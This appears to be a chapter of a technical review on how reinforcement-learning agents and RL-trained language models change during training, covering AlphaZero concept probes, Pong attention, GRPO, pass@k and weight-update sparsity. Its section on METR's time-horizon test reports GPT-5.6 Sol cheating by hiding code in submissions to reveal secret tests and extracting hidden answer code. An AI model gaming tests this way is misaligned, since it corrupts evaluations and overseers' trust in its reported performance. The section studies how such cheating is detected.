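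Tang and Berseth argue that reducing churn should also help preserve plasticity. Earlier work had linked a loss of plasticity to low rank in the matrix of gradient products for every pair of inputs. The rank is low when all the gradients point in similar directions, and the network then can't easily change one prediction without changing the others. Their method, CHAIN, pushes the products for different inputs towards zero, which keeps the rank up.

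They only sketch this argument in the 2024 paper. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues took up the link in a 2025 conference paper, *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) cites that paper. There is a possible drawback, because Lyle and colleagues' work suggests that a network with very little interference between states also generalises poorly.

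### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Churn measures how much a policy changes but not what the agent is learning. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) tracks what a network learned over a million training steps. AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns chess by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses both to look ahead, and training moves the network's outputs towards the search's choices and the actual results.

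The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple one is 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation has separate scores for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For each concept, they trained linear probes on 100,000 positions from human games. If z is a layer's activations and c the concept's value, they chose weights w and a constant b to minimise

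$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 + \lambda |b|$$

The second term penalises the total size of the weights, so the probe uses only a few of the layer's 16,384 activations. They scored numerical concepts on new positions by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where ĉ is the probe's answer and c̄ the concept's average value. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe answers 1, 2 and 2, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

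They repeated this for each of the network's 20 layers and for many saved copies from different points in training. The "what-when-where" plot has training time on one axis, the layer on another, and the probe's score as height. They used the same positions at every point in training. As controls, they trained probes on the board itself and on random numbers in place of a concept.

Stockfish's overall evaluation was hard to decode at first. The decoding score began to rise after about 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps, it was above 0.75 in layers after the tenth. Many other concepts started to become decodable at around 32,000 steps.

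Comparing layers gives information that tracking changes over training time alone wouldn't. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate improved throughout the network, which suggests that the network computes the opponent's possible moves over several layers. Probes for some other concepts, including threats in general, performed best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A t-SNE map of only the last hidden layer, like those made for DQN, could miss this information.

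McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 of these positions where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its search, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for them.

The probes detect correlations, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts. They didn't edit the network's activations, which Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. But McGrath and colleagues did try to predict the network's value estimate from a weighted sum of concepts. Material, the worth of the pieces on the board, began to predict it at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. This relationship is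 also a correlation, but it connects the concepts to one of the network's outputs.

### Openings and a grandmaster's reading

The network's opening moves changed abruptly. For the first 25,000 steps, it gave all moves similar probabilities. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to pawn to e4, White's most popular first move, had risen from 20% to 80%. Some choices were temporary. In one line, the network briefly favoured pawn to d4 as White's second move, then switched to a knight move.

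McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's first moves as White during training with those in human games since the fifteenth century, using entropy to measure their variety. AlphaZero started with 20 equally likely moves, an entropy of 4.32 bits, which fell to about 3 bits or slightly less. Human first moves became more varied, with entropy rising from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone played pawn to e4, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

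Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, read random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero. He did this before seeing the other results. His assessments can be set beside the measurements:

| Training steps | Concepts and value estimates | Openings | Kramnik's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material starts to predict the value estimate | Nearly uniform | Crude grasp of what pieces are worth |
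| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to predict it | Standard moves spreading | Solid on material, but misjudges attacks |
| 64,000 | Stockfish's evaluation is well decoded | Basic openings established | Better at king safety, willing to sacrifice pieces for an attack |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to those in chess books | Slow refinement | Judges much better which attacks will succeed |

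Kramnik also placed material before king safety, which agrees with the value estimates. At 32,000 steps, king safety already helped predict the value estimate, but in his view this version still underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. A concept can therefore affect an agent's evaluation well before the agent judges it accurately.

He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, or short forcing sequences, before long-term positional play. To check this, the researchers had successive versions play each other in 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The later version's advantage was slightly larger in the sharp openings. The version at 64,000 training steps beat the one at 32,000 by a margin of 365 rating points in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones, and the version at 128,000 steps beat the one at 64,000 by 152 and 123. The researchers call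 this circumstantial evidence, and it is weak because the quiet openings also produced more draws, which can shrink the stronger player's advantage regardless of what it has learned.

Other researchers have since used AlphaZero's training history to look for chess ideas that people don't know. They used it to select complex positions, extracted new concepts from the network, and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

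### What agents attend to in three versions of Pong

McGrath and colleagues could draw on chess theory for their concepts. In a simpler game, researchers can ask which objects on the screen affect the agent's output. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) studies A2C agents trained on three versions of Pong: the ordinary game, one with an extra ball that earned no points, and one in which the agent gained a point for hitting the extra ball and lost a point for missing it.

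They measured "attention", meaning how much of the network's output a saliency method attributes to each object. The method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides the credit for it among the neurons in each earlier layer, and finally among the pixels. In the 2025 version by Beylier and colleagues, the attention to object o is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

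where X is the set of test screens, S the most relevant neurons in the last hidden layer, R_k a neuron's share of the credit, and R_o^(k) the part of that neuron's credit that falls on the object. If two neurons have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the ball receives 0.5 of the first neuron's credit and 0.2 of the second's, the ball's attention on that screen is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41.

In all three versions, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and only late in training to the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with a marked rise in the agent's score. A learning curve shows this rise, but not that the network had started responding to the ball much earlier.

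The coincidence doesn't show that attending to the paddle caused the improvement. The researchers in the 2024 paper also picked out the periods of improvement by hand, which makes a match easier to see. Hiding or moving the paddle on the screen at different points in training would test whether the agent had begun to depend on it.

In a test of attention to the balls, two balls moved towards each trained agent, which could reach only one. The agents mostly went for the ball their networks gave more attention. Agents trained with the worthless ball still went for it sometimes, and their networks still gave it some attention.

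The results in Breakout are stronger. Agents trained with A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, another descendant of DQN, all finished with scores of about 400, but the bricks received about 60% of the attention in QR-DQN agents and only about 20% in the other two. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before, but QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at some points in training, a weakness that the attention measure had revealed and the scores had not. Changing the colour of the score display and a wall made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

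In Breakout, attention also moved to the ball and paddle before the score noticeably improved. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that a network must organise its representation before it can learn to act well. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and plotted the policy network's hidden activations during training. In trained networks, states with similar rewards lay close together. Networks given a compressed version of the camera image had this structure even before training, and they learned much faster. After 10,000 episodes with the object in a fixed place, they succeeded almost every time, while networks given the full image succeeded about 20% of the time.

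This supports the idea that a good representation speeds up learning, but not that it has to come first. The compressed images also gave the agents an easier input, and the published snapshots are 5,000 episodes apart, too far apart to show whether the representation or the policy changed first. The untrained networks show that an organised representation isn't enough for an agent to act well.

### Whether the same stages recur

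A sequence of stages seen in one run could be an accident of its random seed. Wilson's thesis, *Beyond learning curves* (2022), examines why runs of the same algorithm turn out differently. Wilson calls learning curves and videos of single episodes "impoverished and partial signals". The thesis develops tools for comparing many runs, and many episodes from a single policy, to identify the distinct solutions an algorithm reaches.

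AlphaZero shows how runs can agree in one respect and differ in another. McGrath and colleagues repeated their concept analysis on a second training run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. They also compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two main replies. After a million steps, the networks gave these replies the following probabilities:

| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
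|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Of the four runs, two settled on one reply and two on the other. The replies are considered about equally good in chess theory, so the choice would hardly affect AlphaZero's strength. Averaging the four runs would give each reply a probability of a little under 50%, which doesn't match the policy of any single run.

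The Pong sequence has broader support. Beylier and colleagues followed ten agents in each version of the game, and 50 fully trained agents per version ended with similar attention profiles. But the 2024 paper describes the common pattern only for agents that trained successfully, so it doesn't show whether failed agents had missed a stage. All of these agents used A2C, whereas in Breakout the early shift towards the ball and paddle occurred under four algorithms, and differences between the algorithms appeared later.

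The order of stages may recur more reliably than their timing. McGrath and colleagues expect that AlphaZero would suddenly adopt standard openings earlier or later if new copies of the network started producing the training games more or less often. The abrupt change in the ForageWorld agents may similarly depend on when the researchers pruned the network.

Averaging scores across agents can also hide sudden changes if they happen at different times. Suppose ten agents each jump from a score of 0 to 1 in a single update, the first after 100,000 steps, the second after 200,000, and so on. Their mean score rises by 0.1 every 100,000 steps, which looks like steady progress, although no agent improved gradually.

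The stages are sometimes visible in the score. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that agents in a small gridworld improved in sharp steps, where their regret (the gap between their return and the best possible one) fell while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. This matches a theory that training moves from simple, poor policies to complex, better ones, though one gridworld is a narrow test. Researchers looking for such steps in other tasks would need to plot each run separately or align the runs at the jump before averaging them.

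## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models, especially at mathematics and programming. Most of the ideas from research on game-playing agents also apply here, but a language model can already do a great deal before this training starts. Researchers therefore have to work out which of its abilities come from reinforcement learning.

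### How the terms carry over

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. An episode is one complete answer or, if the model uses tools, a whole task with many steps.

The reward often comes from an automatic check at the end. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs tests on the code, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

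Language models are least like game-playing agents at the start of training. AlphaZero began with random weights, so it learned its openings from its own games. A language model has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, and most of its behaviour comes from this pretraining. If it checks its own work after reinforcement learning, it may have done so before. Researchers therefore compare it with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning.

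Many methods also train no separate value network. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) as the standard algorithm for RLVR. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer i depends on how its reward rᵢ compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO has no critic, so researchers can't plot value estimates as they did for Atari agents.

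### One test, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's news report on the test, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, describes over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

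METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how it counted those runs:

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

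The estimates differ because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the runs with cheating are excluded.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably, and excluding runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. The lowest comes from counting every run with cheating as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

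Goal misgeneralisation made the CoinRun agent miss the coin and lose reward, but successful cheating raises a model's score. People therefore can't detect cheating from the score alone and have to examine what the model did.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript records the prompt, the text and commands the model produced, and the results it got back. METR found in one transcript that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

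Reviewers first have to choose which runs to read. A random sample lets them estimate how common a behaviour is, but it can easily miss a rare one. If a model cheats in 2% of its runs, a random sample of 50 will contain no cheating about 36% of the time. Reviewers can find more cases by reading suspicious runs, such as surprising successes on hard tasks, but they can't use the share of those runs with cheating to estimate how common it is overall.

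They then "code" each transcript, which means giving it a label according to written rules. METR's rule defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. Some cases will be borderline, particularly if the instructions don't make clear what is allowed. To find out how reliable the labels are, two people can code the same transcripts independently and calculate Cohen's kappa:

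$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of transcripts on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of them labels 10 of 100 transcripts as cheating, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 transcripts, which sounds good. But two people who handed out labels at random at these rates would agree on 82, so kappa is only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. METR's post doesn't report how often its reviewers agreed or how it chose runs for review, so readers can't tell how much the estimate of 11.3 hours depends on borderline cases.

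Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined whether models that answered mathematics problems correctly had reasoned correctly or guessed. They selected the problems in the GSM8K test set that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, where lucky guesses matter most, and read all the reasoning that had led to a correct answer. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the figure was 23 of 25.

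On AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The researchers left out a seventh problem for the base model because the model's reasoning skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether it was sound. Guessing therefore explains few of the successes on GSM8K, but the AIME24 sample is too small to conclude much from.

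Written reasoning is an imperfect record of a model's computation, so even sound reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding correct answers doesn't fix this.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

Yue and colleagues made these checks as part of a larger study of whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

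$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

The researchers found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared base and trained versions of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some further training. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about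 9% more problems than the trained version with 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

The trained model's less varied answers explain part of this. When the researchers made its answers as random as the base model's, its results with many attempts improved, but the base model was still ahead. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, which is called distillation, did better than its base model at every number of attempts k. The test can therefore detect when training expands what a model can solve.

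To check whether the trained model's reasoning was already available to the base model, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the model gives to each of them in turn. The base model found the trained model's answers about as predictable as its own more typical ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

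This part of the evidence is weak. It covers 16 answers from each model to each of two problems, and perplexity is an average, so a few important tokens may barely affect it. If the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens have a probability of 0.01 instead, it rises only to 1.16, even though the base model would almost never choose all ten.

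*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) cites two 2025 papers that reach more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR implicitly encourages correct reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones. The second claim depends partly on what counts as new. A base model might be able to perform two steps separately but almost never combine them. If it learns to combine them reliably, it has gained a useful ability, even though neither step is new.

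*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the pattern holds for standard training, but not that it limits reinforcement learning in general. The model learns only from its own attempts, so a problem it never solves gives it no successful reasoning to reinforce. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight answers will include a success only about 0.08% of the time. A curriculum, which orders the training problems, could help if practice on easier problems makes success on harder ones more likely. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much more training would change their result. Their measurements are good evidence about the models they tested but don't show that reinforcement learning can never add abilities.

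### Which tokens change

The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, looked for the places in an answer where training had changed the policy. They took answers written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and, at every position, compared the probabilities that the base and trained models gave to the next token. Schaul and colleagues measured churn in a similar way, but between successive updates. The Qwen team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

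$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{\text{base}} + \pi_{\text{RL}})$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token probabilities is 0 when the models agree and at most about 0.69. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and training reverses them, the divergence is 0.37. If training only moves them to 0.88 and 0.12, it is about 0.0005.

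On AIME24 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with GRPO, and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, which restricts the policy less. The changes were largest on average near the start of an answer, where the model may be choosing an approach, with a smaller rise near the end. Training could affect a word in one place and not in another. "The" was among the most common tokens at positions with large changes, but the probabilities hardly changed at most of its occurrences.

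Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because at most of the unchanged positions the base model already gave one token a high probability, as it might when copying a number from the previous line. But supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed the probabilities at many more positions, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the pattern.

The researchers then tested whether the changed tokens affect performance. As the base model wrote an answer, they replaced a small fraction of its token choices with the trained model's. As they replaced more, the base model's performance gradually rose to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered the trained model's performance to the base level. These results are good evidence that a few token choices account for most of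 the gain.

At the positions with large changes, training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already plausible under the base model. This supports Yue and colleagues' view at the level of single tokens. It doesn't settle the argument about abilities, because the base model can still be very unlikely to produce a long sequence of tokens that are each plausible.

### How many weights change

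The weights also seemed to change very little. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven algorithms. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the original model with each of two algorithms, DPO and PRIME, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored as well as the fully trained ones or better, and over 90% of their weights were the same. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed were the same ones, compared with 37% expected by chance. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly changes a small subnetwork and leaves most other weights untouched.

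Later work challenged that conclusion. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only about three significant digits, so the smallest change it can record depends on the size of the weight. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. A weight of 0.001 can move to the next value bfloat16 can store, about 0.000008 away, and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that allows for this and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged in a newer set of models. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

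*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains how rounding produces this effect. About 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values didn't change. An update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. A typical update is about 0.000003, so it would take around 26 updates in the same direction to change the stored value. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small updates add up.

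Mukherjee's later work also attributes the sparsity to tiny updates and rounding. *Do We Need Adam* (2026) adds that plain gradient descent changes fewer weights than AdamW, the more common optimiser. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, however, because the visible changes fall on many of the same weights in different runs. Zhu and colleagues found this overlap even when the runs used different data and algorithms.

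Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tried to predict the important weights before training. For each weight θᵢ, they calculated the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own answers are to a small change in that weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

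The expected gradient for a weight provably can't exceed √Fᵢ times the standard deviation of the rewards. If Fᵢ is 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the expected gradient is at most 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, allowing only the weights with the highest Fisher information to change. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. Because the researchers chose the weights in advance, this result is stronger evidence than one from retraining weights already known to have changed. It shows that a small set of weights can be enough for most of the improvement, though ordinary training may also use others.

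None of these counts shows what a model has learned. Changing one activation redirected the maze agent, so a small change in the weights could also have a large effect on behaviour.

### Value information that doesn't guide the choice

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked inside language models for estimates of how good each action is. They studied two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the models instructions for two tasks but didn't train them on either, so the results are about language models acting as agents, not the effects of reinforcement learning.

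In the first task, Grid, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 map and sees only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In the second, WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a request. The agents often alternated between the same two actions. The smaller Qwen model did this in 81% of Grid episodes and reached the goal in only 13%.

The researchers trained linear probes on the models' activations before the model had written anything. In Grid, the probe estimated how far each move would leave the agent from the goal, given the obstacles it had seen. In WebShop, the probe predicted which of two products was the better one to click on. To find the right answer, the researchers let the agent continue 40 times from each choice and averaged the rewards. They then compared the probe's preferred action with the agent's:

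| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

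In Grid, the probe was right in nearly every case where the agent chose badly. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation, meaning that the model contains information about which action is better but doesn't reliably use it.

The comparison favours the probe, which learned from correct answers for 1,200 Grid maps, while the agent had no training on the task. The probe may also compute part of the value itself, by combining information about obstacles that the model never turned into a value. The researchers showed that the probe did better than simple rules, such as moving towards the goal in a straight line. A stronger comparison would be a probe trained directly on the map, like the baseline Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban.

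Luo and colleagues also tried to make the agents use the information by pushing their activations in the probe's direction, but this had little consistent effect on the agents' choices. A direction that reveals the better action therefore needn't be one that the model acts on. They then measured how the activations changed when the values of the actions changed. In Grid, they compared two copies of a prompt, one with a cell marked as blocked and the other with the same cell marked as free. Edits based on these differences shifted the agents' choices more consistently, particularly in later layers, while random edits of the same size did not.

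The researchers used the probe to choose the better action and these edits to encourage it. In Grid, this raised the smaller Qwen model's success from 14 to 30 of 100 test maps. The other two models improved by 6 and 9 maps, which may be partly due to chance. In WebShop, the larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the other models gained less.

These results show that the edits can improve decisions, but not that they work by making the agent use its value estimates. The Grid edits come from prompts that differ in whether a cell is blocked, so they may make the model respond as though an obstacle blocked the worse move. Subtracting the cheese vector had a similar effect on the maze agent, which mostly behaved as though the cheese were absent. This explanation doesn't apply to the WebShop edits, which come from differences between products, but those edits could still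 carry information about a product other than its value.
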